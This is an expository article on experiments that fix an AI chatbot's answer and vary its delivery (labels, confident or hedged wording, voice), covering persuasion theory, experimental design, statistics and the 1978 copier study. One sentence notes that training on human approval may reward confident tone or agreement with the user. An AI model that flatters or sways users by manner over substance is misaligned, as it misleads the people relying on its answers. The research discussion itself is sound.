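# Experiments that hold an AI message constant and vary how it is delivered

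## What a message says and how it is delivered

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish the content of a message from its delivery. Content means the claims, evidence and arguments offered for the message's conclusion. A delivery cue, such as tone, length, a named author or a voice, is a feature of a message or its presentation that can change while the content stays the same.

Suppose someone asks an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot whether to repair a ten-year-old washing machine with a worn drum bearing. The answer could arrive in any of these forms:

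- "Replace it. The repair would cost about half the price of a new machine, and other parts of the same age are likely to fail soon."
- The same words under the line "Written by an appliance engineer".
- The same words with a different opening: "Definitely replace it. There is no doubt about this."
- The plain version again, spoken aloud in a humanlike voice.

All four versions give the same two reasons, the price of the repair and the age of the other parts. If people who get one version believe it more than people who get another, the delivery made the difference. The engineer's name may have impressed readers who never thought about the price. Or readers may have reasoned that an engineer has seen many old machines fail, which is a fair reason to believe the answer if an engineer really wrote it. An evidential cue is a delivery cue that correlates with truth or reliability, so that a reasonable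 person could give it weight. Confident wording can be one too, provided the chatbot uses "definitely" only when it is likely to be right. It is harder to see how a pleasant voice could be evidence for a claim about drum bearings.

A fixed-content experiment gives every group the same content and randomly assigns the delivery cues. For example, Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people policy messages labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. The messages shifted views of the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

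### Attitude change, perceived persuasiveness and reliance

"Believing a version more" can mean several things, and researchers measure them separately. Attitude change is the difference between a person's position before and after a message, or between the positions of people who saw the message and a control group who did not. Perceived persuasiveness is a reader's rating of how convincing the message is. Reliance means adopting or acting on an AI system's answer, which is different from saying that one trusts the system. A person might rate the spoken answer the most convincing of the four, keep her earlier opinion of old washing machines, and still order a new one because the chatbot recommended it.

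Experiments have found gaps between how persuasive people rate an AI model and how much it changes their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with an AI model given a hidden prompt to argue for or against. People rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. People who already agreed with the model had less room to move toward its position, though only 3% of participants were at the end of the scale. Some of the movement toward the opposing model may also have been ordinary drift back to the middle between the two measurements, since the study had no group that skipped the conversation.

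People can also find one advisor more convincing than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with an AI chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the AI and human advisors, when they suggested an amount, suggested almost the same one, about £36.

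Even a real change in attitude is a poor predictor of action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support and sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition had no significant correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). The result was similar across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment (r = 0.18). Correlations over so few conditions are rough, but a more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. In the first experiment, a prompt to supply information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but signing rose by about 12 percentage points with the information prompt and 13 with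 the others.

Trust and reliance can also diverge. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that sets out the claims and evidence behind an AI system's answers about scholarly papers. Participants reported trusting the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change in reliance.

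The advice and petition experiments did not hold content constant, and they were not meant to. In the donation study, the AI advisors wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisors. The AI advisors also shared facts about the charity more often. The ratings alone don't show whether people admired the extra facts or the fluent, attentive way the AI presented them.

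### Two dual-process accounts of persuasion

Psychologists were studying when delivery matters long before chatbots existed, and by the 1970s their results conflicted. Attributing a message to an expert made it more persuasive in some experiments, had no effect in others and made it less persuasive in a few. Around 1980, psychologists proposed two models to explain this pattern, both based on the idea that people process messages in two different ways.

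Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, base their account on elaboration, the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to the issue. Elaboration runs along a continuum from no thought about the arguments to a full examination of every one. Near the high end, people take the "central route", and their attitudes depend on how they judge the arguments. Near the low end, they take the "peripheral route", in which a simple cue such as an attractive speaker changes their attitudes without any scrutiny of the arguments. How much a person elaborates depends on motivation, for instance whether the issue affects them, and on ability, which includes knowledge of the subject and freedom from distraction. As either falls, cues have more influence. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that attitudes formed by the central route last longer,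 resist counterarguments better and are better guides to behaviour.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), tested the prediction about cues. The researchers played 145 students at the University of Missouri a recording that called for a compulsory exam before graduation. The same man read every version. The researchers told some students that the recording was based on a report by a local high school class, and others that it was based on a report by a national commission led by a Princeton professor. The recording gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. It said the exam would begin either the following year, so these students would have to take it, or ten years later. The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam on a standardised scale, on which students who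 heard no message averaged −0.18.

| Start of exam | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

In simple averages of these cells, attitudes were about 1.1 points higher with strong arguments than with weak ones among students who might have to sit the exam, and about 0.3 points higher among those who would not. The expert source raised attitudes by about 0.1 points in the first group and 0.7 in the second. Changing the source while keeping the arguments the same therefore shifted attitudes mainly among students with little at stake. The arguments also affected how listeners saw the source. Strong arguments raised ratings of the speaker's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 on an 11-point scale, while the expert source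 raised them only from 5.7 to 6.8.

Chaiken (1980) developed the other model independently. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* contrasts systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, with heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as "people generally agree with people they like". The rule saves effort but is less reliable, so she expected people to use it when little depended on being right. In one of her experiments, 80 students at the University of Toronto read a case for a three-term academic year. It contained either five arguments from an administrator who had insulted the students and their city, or one argument from an administrator who had praised them. Students who thought the change was years away were persuaded more by the likable administrator's single argument (their opinions moved 4.68 points on a 15-point scale, against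 2.18). Those who expected it soon were persuaded more by the five arguments (3.73 against 2.78), though that difference was not significant.

Her larger experiment varied likability and the number of arguments separately. Comparing the groups in pairs showed the predicted pattern, but the interactions that the theory implies were not statistically significant. Petty and colleagues also objected that the number of arguments can itself serve as a cue, because a listener who weighs none of them can still notice that there are many. For this reason, their own recordings always contained eight arguments.

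Chaiken's model came to include that rule explicitly. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) lists "argument length equals argument strength" among the rules people use, along with "experts know best". In the mature theory, people prefer the easier mode of thinking and put in more effort only while they are less confident in a judgement than they want to be. Cues therefore matter most when people are content with a rough answer or lack the time or knowledge to do better.

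Both modes can also operate at once. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which people read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, either from *Consumer Reports* or from a shop's promotional pamphlet. Among people with a strong reason to judge accurately, clear arguments outweighed the source when the two conflicted. When they agreed, each had a separate effect. When the arguments were ambiguous, even these careful readers had more favourable thoughts about the same description if it came from the magazine.

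Chaiken and Ledgerwood present this as a difference from the elaboration likelihood model, which they say treats the two routes as mutually exclusive. The model's 1986 text, however, describes a continuum along which cues become "relatively less important" as scrutiny increases.

In both models, the same feature can play different roles, which matters a good deal for experiments on delivery. For Petty and Cacioppo, it can serve as an argument, act as a peripheral cue, or change how much people think and in which direction. They imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in mountain country above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. To a teenage smoker who cares about image, the scene is relevant information about the product. To an older non-smoker, it is pleasant scenery that may briefly make the brand more likable. A teenage non-smoker might be swayed by the list simply because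 it is long. In another experiment Petty and colleagues report, rhetorical questions changed how much people thought. The questions led people to think harder about a message on a remote topic but disrupted their thinking when the topic was personally relevant. In Chaiken's model, a source can trigger a rule of thumb or bias how people read the arguments, and systematic thinkers may examine the source itself as part of the evidence.

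The engineer's name on the washing-machine answer could affect readers in any of these ways. One reader accepts the advice because she assumes engineers know best. Another considers what an engineer would have noticed that she has not. A third reads the cost comparison more closely because the name makes it seem worth her time. All three might end up with the same attitude, so comparing group averages would not show how the name had influenced them.

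Some psychologists doubt that two processes are needed. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a "unimodel" with a single route, in which people treat both sources and arguments as evidence and draw conclusions from them. The two differ mainly in how long or difficult they are to take in. If they are right, the contrast between cues and arguments arises partly because experiments used short, easy cues and long, demanding arguments.

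### Why delivery matters for AI

An AI system can give the same answer in a different tone, length or persona with very little effort, whereas a human adviser has one voice and a limited range of manners. Eder and colleagues used only written instructions to make one model act as an extrovert or an introvert. On a personality questionnaire, the extrovert version scored 5.00 out of 5 for extroversion and the introvert version scored 1.27.

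Everyday AI answers already often appeal to authority. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched logs of real chatbot conversations for phrases that invoke research, reports or experts. Among 368,644 answers with a checkable claim or recommendation to which the user responded, 31.9% contained such a phrase and 1.33% contained a written web address. The first figure is approximate because the search matched word patterns, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that readers often see evidence invoked with nothing attached that they could inspect.

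She may also be unable to judge the content herself. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. People who never learned the correct answers adopted the position of an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and that of an always-right one 38% of the time. When people were told the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. Both dual-process models predict that cues matter most when people have little ability to evaluate arguments, but the experiments did not isolate such cues. Conversation with the assistant persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer, but conversation adds arguments as well as manner, and separating their effects would require holding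 the content constant.

Training is another reason for concern. Developers commonly train AI systems to give answers that people approve of, which may reward a confident tone, agreement with the user, or anything else that wins approval.

Philosophers call influence "bypassing" when it does not engage a person's capacity to weigh reasons. A delivery effect may be an example of bypassing, but a reader who believes an answer because an expert wrote it may be weighing a good kind of reason.

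## How researchers keep the content fixed

A fixed-content experiment measures how much a change of delivery alters people's responses to the same content. The quantity it estimates is

τ = E[Y(c, d₁) − Y(c, d₀)]

Here c is the content, such as the advice to replace the washing machine and the two reasons for it. The deliveries d₁ and d₀ are two ways of presenting it, say with and without the line "Written by an appliance engineer". Y(c, d₁) is the response a person would give after reading the advice with that line, for instance a rating from 0 to 100 of how sensible it is to replace the machine, and Y(c, d₀) is the response the same person would give without it. E is the average over the population of interest, so τ is the average effect of adding the line.

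Researchers can't observe both responses from one person, because someone who has read the advice with the engineer's name can no longer read it for the first time without the name. Instead, they assign people at random and compare the groups. If a coin toss decides who sees the name, the two groups are alike on average in age, stubbornness, knowledge of washing machines and everything else. The average rating in the group without the name then estimates what the other group's average would have been without it. If the averages are 68 with the name and 61 without, the estimated effect is 7 points. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide, describes such a difference as the effect of the treatment plus some random noise.

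Comparing confident and hesitant answers in ordinary chatbot logs could mix the effect of confidence with the effects of other differences, since the confident answers might also be shorter or concern easier questions. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) call the combined effect of a feature and everything that usually accompanies it the "natural" effect. In film scripts, for example, humour tends to come with optimism. The "isolated" effect is the effect of humour alone, with the rest of the language following the same distribution in humorous and humourless texts. A fixed-content experiment is designed to estimate the isolated effect of a cue, and does so to the extent that its versions differ only in that cue.

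Researchers also have to decide what counts as content. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give the example of an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. She can't change the topic or the prerequisites, but she can make the description more direct or less formal. Their method leaves the user to define what must stay the same. They count "terse or detailed" as a matter of style, which is debatable, since a more detailed description usually makes more claims.

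### Five ways to build the versions

The safest way to keep the content fixed is to change only the label above the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, everyone assigned to a given policy read the same message. But the meaning of some words depends on who wrote them. "In my experience, these bearings don't last" is testimony if an engineer writes it, but close to meaningless from a chatbot. Omitting the label isn't neutral either, because readers make their own guesses about the author. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

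Word substitution changes a few words in the text. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, edited AI explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes. They used words such as "might", "possibly" and "seems" for a hedged tone, and "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt" for a confident one. This method preserves the structure of the text, but changing these words may also change part of the claim.

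Having a language model rewrite the answers usually makes them read more naturally, but it also gives the model more chances to alter the content. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had a model make neutral answers less or more confident, using phrases they supplied. One of the hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer". If the question is where the 2016 Olympics took place, putting that hedge before "Rio de Janeiro" comes close to retracting the answer.

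Instructions to keep the meaning help, but models don't always follow them. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, had language models produce variants of persuasive texts, mostly with prompts to preserve the original meaning. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the variants and both accepted 88.2% of them. Most of the failures were small factual deviations. Length also increased, from an average of 72 words in the originals to 79 in the paraphrases and 87 in the versions rewritten for a stronger effect.

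Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a language model instructed to change one concept in a text can also change others that usually accompany it, because the model has learned which words go together in real texts. They propose a statistical correction that uses the model's internal numerical representation of each text to adjust for the other features. The correction assumes what they call separability, which means that the feature of interest can change while the others stay the same.

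Researchers can also keep the whole answer and add material that carries no information, such as a polite preamble or a reason that explains nothing. Such material is hard to write. For example, "After weighing several factors, I'd replace it" implies that there were several factors. Even pure repetition makes the answer longer, so comparing it with the original mixes the effect of the added words with the effect of length. Giving a third group equally long filler of another kind can help separate the two effects.

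Changing the medium, for example from on-screen text to a spoken answer, keeps the words the same but changes much else. A voice has an apparent age, sex and accent. Stress can also change the meaning of a sentence. Stressing "about" in "the repair would cost about half the price" makes the figure sound less certain than it does in print. Readers can skim or reread, while listeners have to follow at the speaker's pace. If the spoken version changes more minds, that may be because people took in more of it, which a memory test on the content can check.

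### When a change of tone changes the claim

Suppose the chatbot adds a sentence about how to treat the next machine. The table gives three versions of it.

| Wording | Sentence | Evidence that would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | Overloading the drum may cause the bearing to wear out early. | Overloading never wears out a bearing early |
| Neutral | Overloading the drum causes the bearing to wear out early. | Bearings last just as long in overloaded machines as in others |
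| Certain | Overloading the drum definitely causes the bearing to wear out early. | Bearings last just as long in overloaded machines as in others |

A good test of whether the content has changed is to ask whether one version could be true while another is false. By this test, "may cause" and "causes" differ in content. If overloading shortened the life of a few badly made bearings and left the rest unharmed, the sentence with "may cause" would be true and the one with "causes", read as a general claim, would be false. A person who is more impressed by "causes" may therefore be responding to a stronger claim. "Causes" and "definitely causes" assert the same thing about bearings and differ only in expressed confidence, meaning how certain the wording sounds.

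Park and colleagues' word lists have the same problem. "Might" and "definitely" suggest very different probabilities, and even their markers for the neutral tone included "likely", which also expresses a probability. Their hedged and confident versions therefore differ in the strength of their claims as well as in tone.

A cleaner design puts the confidence in a separate sentence. In both versions, the chatbot could say in the same words that overloading causes early bearing wear, then add either "I'm certain of this" or "I'm not certain of this". The added sentence still gives readers information, but about how far to rely on the chatbot. Some readers will still hear the uncertain version as a weaker claim, so researchers may want to ask them what they thought the chatbot was claiming.

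### What readers infer from a cue

A cue can change what readers believe about other matters even when the content of two versions is word-for-word the same. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call the absence of such changes "information equivalence". If Z is 1 for people who get the cue and 0 for people who don't, and Bᵢ is person i's beliefs about relevant background facts, the condition is Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every person.

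In 2015 they tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and all said whether they would support using force against it. They also answered questions about ten other features of the country, such as its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. Most of these questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier. A present-day label shouldn't alter such facts, so the questions served as placebo tests, which are checks for an effect where there should be none. In the basic version of the experiment, the answers to all ten differed between the groups. People who had read "democracy" were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country with ties to the United States.

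Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They told people that the situation was general and not about any specific country. This did little.
- They stated some background facts outright, such as the country's alliances and trade. This mainly reduced the differences on those facts and on closely related ones.
- They made the type of government a matter of luck. In this version an army officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. The president either died, which led to a military coup, or survived, and the democracy survived too. This worked best, since an assassin's aim has no obvious connection with a country's religion or wealth.

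The democracy label reduced support for war in every version, and slightly more in the assassination story than in the others, so the extra inferences did not create the effect in this case.

An experiment on delivery can use the same method. Researchers might tell readers that a repair website assigns each question to an engineer or a chatbot by lottery, so that the engineer's name no longer suggests that the question was hard. Such stories need care because the result of the lottery can itself affect what readers believe. When Dafoe and colleagues described a firm that gave out childcare places by lottery, people who read that they had won still formed somewhat different beliefs about the firm from people who read that they had lost, possibly because the winners assumed there were plenty of places.

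Readers may still infer that an engineer knows more about washing machines than a chatbot does. Whether that inference is a problem depends on the purpose of the experiment. A website owner who wants to know what will happen if they add the engineer's name should count the inference as part of the effect. A psychologist who wants to know whether the name sways people who expect both authors to be equally accurate has to remove the inference or measure it. In both cases, random assignment gives the total effect but can't show how much of it comes from this inference.

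### Hidden features and single messages

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, describe a problem in the text itself. Changing a message's tone requires changing its words, and the new words can bring features that the researcher never measured. A version rewritten to sound certain may also be shorter, blunter and easier to read. If these features affect readers too, randomly assigning people to texts can't separate their effects from the effect of the certain tone. Fong and Grimmer call this problem aliasing, and it can occur even when readers infer nothing about the background.

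An experiment with one message per condition estimates the effect of a cue only in that message. The word "definitely" may help in advice about washing machines but sound absurd in advice about poetry. To extend the result to other messages, a researcher has to assume that the effect doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Fong and Grimmer reviewed articles in two leading political science journals that reported experiments using texts as treatments. Of 29 survey experiments, 97% had a single text per condition, and 66% were at risk of aliasing.

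Writing more messages helps with this problem, but recruiting more readers doesn't. Suppose the effect of a cue varies from message to message with a standard deviation of s. If an experiment uses k randomly chosen messages of the relevant kind, the choice of messages alone gives the average effect a standard error of s/√k, however many people read each one. If s is 2 points, this error is 1 point with four messages and 0.2 points with a hundred. Different messages are also unlikely to share accidental features, unless the rewriting introduces the same ones every time.

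Experiments on AI answers vary widely in how many items they use. Gallegos and colleagues used four policy messages. Wu and colleagues used 120 factual claims and 120 opinions, with answers to each at three levels of confidence and two levels of detail. Park and colleagues used 400 scenes, but randomly assigned each explanation one tone and showed each participant a single explanation. People in different tone groups therefore mostly read about different scenes, so the content was the same across groups only on average.

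### Checking the versions and the readers

Before an experiment begins, annotators can compare the versions and judge whether the claims match. Park and colleagues had annotators check the errors planted in some explanations. In a sample of 120, the annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended one in 3.3%. The checks on tone were much less thorough. The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words) on average and contained the intended markers of certainty, but neither result establishes that the meaning stayed the same.

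Researchers can also check the content by asking participants about it. After each of the AI's answers, Wu and colleagues asked people which side it had taken, and they got this wrong in 9.8% of trials. The hedged wording doesn't seem to have been the cause, since the 712 mistakes were spread fairly evenly across low-confidence (246), neutral (218) and high-confidence (248) answers.

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants noticed and believed the cue. In the policy experiment, 94.6% of people with the AI label and 89.3% of people with the human label believed it. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, warn that dropping the others can bias the estimate in either direction and by an unknown amount. Random assignment makes the groups alike, and removing people because of something they said after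 seeing the cue can undo that.

Suppose two groups of 100 people read the same AI-written message, one group with an AI label and the other with a human label. Each group contains ten sceptics who can recognise AI prose and never change their minds. The other 90 move by 10 points whatever the label. Both groups move by 9 points on average, so the label has no effect. But the sceptics in the human-label group fail the check on whether participants believed the label, while those in the AI-label group pass. Once the researcher drops the people who failed, the human-label group averages 10 points and the AI-label group still averages 9, so the exclusions alone give the human label a one-point advantage.

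The results of Gallegos and colleagues moved in this direction. Among all participants, support for the policies was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label. After excluding people who failed the check, the gap was 1.82 points and close to significant (p = 0.063). The larger gap could be the label's real effect on people who believed it, or it could reflect a difference between the people left in the two groups.

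Researchers can estimate the effect on believers without dropping anyone by dividing the gap between the full groups by the amount that the label changed beliefs about the author. For these data, the estimate is between 1.1 and 1.2 points, assuming the label affects attitudes only through those beliefs. Researchers who only want to exclude inattentive people can test attention before the cue appears, so that the cue can't influence who passes.

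### How many people an experiment needs

Researchers usually express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group must be about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, 80% of results will be significant. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, from about 390 people per group for d = 0.2 to about 1,570 for d = 0.1.

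Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 500 people per label, enough to detect a 3-point difference on their 100-point scale. To detect a 1-point difference, they would have needed nine times as many, or about 4,500 per label.

Detecting an interaction takes even more people. Dual-process theories predict, for instance, that an expert source matters more to people with little at stake. Testing this means measuring the difference between two differences. In an experiment with four equal groups, a main effect is the difference between two halves of the participants. The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, so its standard error is twice as large. An interaction as big as a main effect therefore needs about four times the sample. For d = 0.2, the total rises from about 785 people to about 3,140. If the interaction is half as big as the main effect, it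 needs about sixteen times the sample. The experiment that played recordings about a compulsory exam to 145 students, divided among eight groups, could have detected only a large interaction.

Measuring attitudes both before and after a message reduces noise, so a study needs fewer people. Showing each person many messages also helps. Wu and colleagues, for example, had 304 participants each judge 24 AI answers. But people who see both hedged and confident answers may notice the contrast and respond to it.

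### Testing for the absence of an effect

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but also with the other values in the confidence interval. For the AI label against the human label, the 95% interval ran from −2.89 to 0.80 points, so the AI label might have lowered support by almost 3 points or raised it by almost 1. Wu and colleagues also found no significant interaction between the confidence of an answer and its level of detail. They had chosen their sample size to detect an interaction strong enough to cut the odds of changing sides by almost half, so they could easily have missed a weaker one.

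An equivalence test can provide positive evidence that an effect is negligible. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out an effect at or below the negative margin, and separately whether they rule out one at or above the positive margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the true effect lies between the margins. The same conclusion follows if the 90% confidence interval falls entirely between them.

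The published intervals from the policy experiment are enough to work this out, as the table shows. The 90% intervals are approximate.

| Comparison | 90% interval, in points | Within a margin of 3? | Within a margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | −1.4 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| AI label against human label | −2.6 to 0.5 | Yes | No |
| AI label against human label, without people who failed the check | −3.4 to −0.2 | No | No |

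The evidence that an AI label makes little difference is stronger when the label is compared with no label than when it is compared with a human label. The comparison with a human label also depends on which participants the researchers exclude. Gallegos and colleagues used a difference of 3 points to plan their sample size, but they did not declare it as an equivalence margin. It would be a generous margin, since it is nearly a third of the messages' average effect.

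## Reasons that carry no information: the copier experiment

A placebic reason has the form of an explanation but adds no relevant information. The term comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a paper best known for an experiment at a photocopier. The researchers wanted to know how often people outside the laboratory pay attention to the meaning of what someone says to them.

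An experimenter sat in a library at the City University of New York, at a table with a view of the copier. When someone had put papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first. The researchers randomly assigned 120 people to hear one of three requests:

- **No reason:** "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
- **Placebic reason:** the same words, followed by "because I have to make copies".
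- **Real reason:** the same words, followed by "because I'm in a rush".

The experimenter sometimes had 20 pages to copy instead of 5. Langer and colleagues counted the favour as small if the person being asked had more pages than the experimenter, and large if they had fewer, so even five pages was a large favour to ask of someone copying a two-page letter. The table shows how many people agreed.

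| Favour | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| Both together | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

People agreed to a small favour about as often after the empty reason as after the real one. When the favour was large, they agreed no more often after the empty reason than after no reason at all.

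### The script hypothesis

Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They thought people handle many everyday exchanges by following a script, a familiar sequence of events they can go through without considering what is new this time. For the copier they proposed the script "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". Someone following it notices that the stranger has given a reason, but doesn't check what the reason is.

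The three wordings test this idea. "Because I have to make copies" tells a person at a copier nothing new, so people who take in the meaning should treat the placebic request like the one with no reason, while people who follow the script should treat it like the one with a real reason. Langer and colleagues expected people to drop the script and listen if the favour took some effort or the request had an unfamiliar structure. The prediction about effort is close to the claim in dual-process theories that cues have most influence when little is at stake.

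Langer and colleagues called scripted behaviour "mindless", meaning that people ignore the details most relevant to the decision. They acknowledged that their subjects may have been thinking about something else in the situation, which the experiments could not detect.

Two more experiments tested the idea by post. In the first, the researchers mailed a pointless five-item questionnaire (one item asked whether movies or plays are more enjoyable) to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people picked from the telephone directory. The cover letter either requested or demanded its return, and was either signed or unsigned. Langer and colleagues assumed that signed requests and unsigned demands were the familiar forms. They expected physicians, who presumably got more mail, to respond more often to these than to the unfamiliar forms. Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires with a familiar letter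 and 32% of those with an unfamiliar one. Among the other recipients, the figures were 20% and 37%. The researchers had expected no difference in that group, and suggested afterwards that office workers are used to different forms of letter.

To find out what kind of memo was familiar before the other postal experiment, they collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the university. Of these, 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who got one of the other three forms. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test. It is also unclear whether returning the memo was thoughtless, since a secretary might reasonably assume that an odd but effortless instruction in the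 internal mail had a purpose.

### How much the copier figures can support

The groups at the copier were small. The standard error of a difference between two percentages is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who agreed and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the placebic reason against no reason among everyone, this is √(0.5 × 0.5/40 + 0.375 × 0.625/40), or about 11 percentage points. The next table gives the main comparisons, with approximate 95% intervals.

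| Effect of the placebic reason | Gain, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.5 | 11 | −9 to 34 |
| Small favours | 33 | 14 | 6 to 61 |
| Large favours | 0 | 12 | −24 to 24 |
| Small-favour gain minus large-favour gain | 33 | 19 | −3 to 70 |

Across all 120 people, the data do not establish that the empty reason helped. The script hypothesis concerns small favours, where the gain is more than two standard errors from zero. But that gain comes from only five people, since 14 of 15 agreed when given the empty reason and 9 of 15 agreed when given none. If two of the 14 had refused, the gain would have been 20 points with a standard error of 16. The standard error formula is also unreliable for groups this small and percentages this close to 100. Fisher's exact test, which does not use that formula, gives p = 0.08.

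The paper reports a clearer result (p < 0.05) because it used a slightly different test, which combined the two groups who heard a reason and compared them with the group who heard none. In the combined group, 29 of 31 people agreed. This is fairly good evidence that giving some reason helps with a small favour, but weaker evidence that an empty reason helps, because about half of those 31 people had heard a real one.

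The last row of the table bears on the claim that people stop being mindless when the favour is large. If that is true, an empty reason should help more with small favours than with large ones, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The similar agreement rates for empty and good reasons, 93% and 94%, are also weak evidence, because a good reason can hardly raise the rate when 14 in 15 people already agree to an empty one.

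People with a lot to copy were more likely to end up in the small-favour groups, so the two rows of results differ in the kinds of people asked as well as in the size of the favour. This does not affect comparisons of wordings within a row, because the researchers assigned the wordings at random.

A man who knew the hypotheses ran half of the sessions, and a woman who didn't know them ran the other half. People agreed more often when she asked. Langer and colleagues report that the wording had much the same effect for both experimenters, but dividing 120 people by wording, favour and experimenter leaves about ten in each group, too few for a useful check. An experimenter who expects "because I have to make copies" to work may say it with a warmer smile, a problem researchers avoid when they play a recording to every group.

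Later accounts have often made the result simpler and stronger. In the experiment, more than a third of people agreed without a reason, and half refused when the reason was placebic. *Generalization and truth*, a 2009 Language Log post by the linguist Mark Liberman, discusses a summary in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people rejected requests without a reason and accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation.

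### Folkes's studies and later replications

The script hypothesis implies that, for a small favour, the kind of reason shouldn't matter. Folkes tested this in four studies, three of them at copying machines (*Mindlessness or mindfulness*, 1985). The first, with 82 people, compared a reason outside the asker's control ("because I feel really sick") with one within it ("because I don't want to wait"). People complied less with the second. In the next two studies, with 42 and 96 people, people also complied less with controllable reasons than with the requests from the 1978 experiment, and neither study reproduced that experiment's pattern of results. In the fourth, 69 undergraduates received instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and Folkes again concluded from the pattern of compliance that people were processing what the asker said.

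With samples like these, failing to reproduce a pattern is weak evidence that it isn't real. The more important finding is that, in three studies, people responded to what the reason revealed about the person asking. "Because I don't want to wait" has the same grammatical form as "because I have to make copies", so people who respond only to the form should accept both.

Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal that these results did not change their position that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. A claim that people sometimes ignore the content of a reason fits almost any result unless it specifies in advance when they will. Their 1978 paper did limit the effect to small favours and familiar forms of request, but it is hard to see how either condition would make people listen to "I don't want to wait" while they ignored "I have to make copies".

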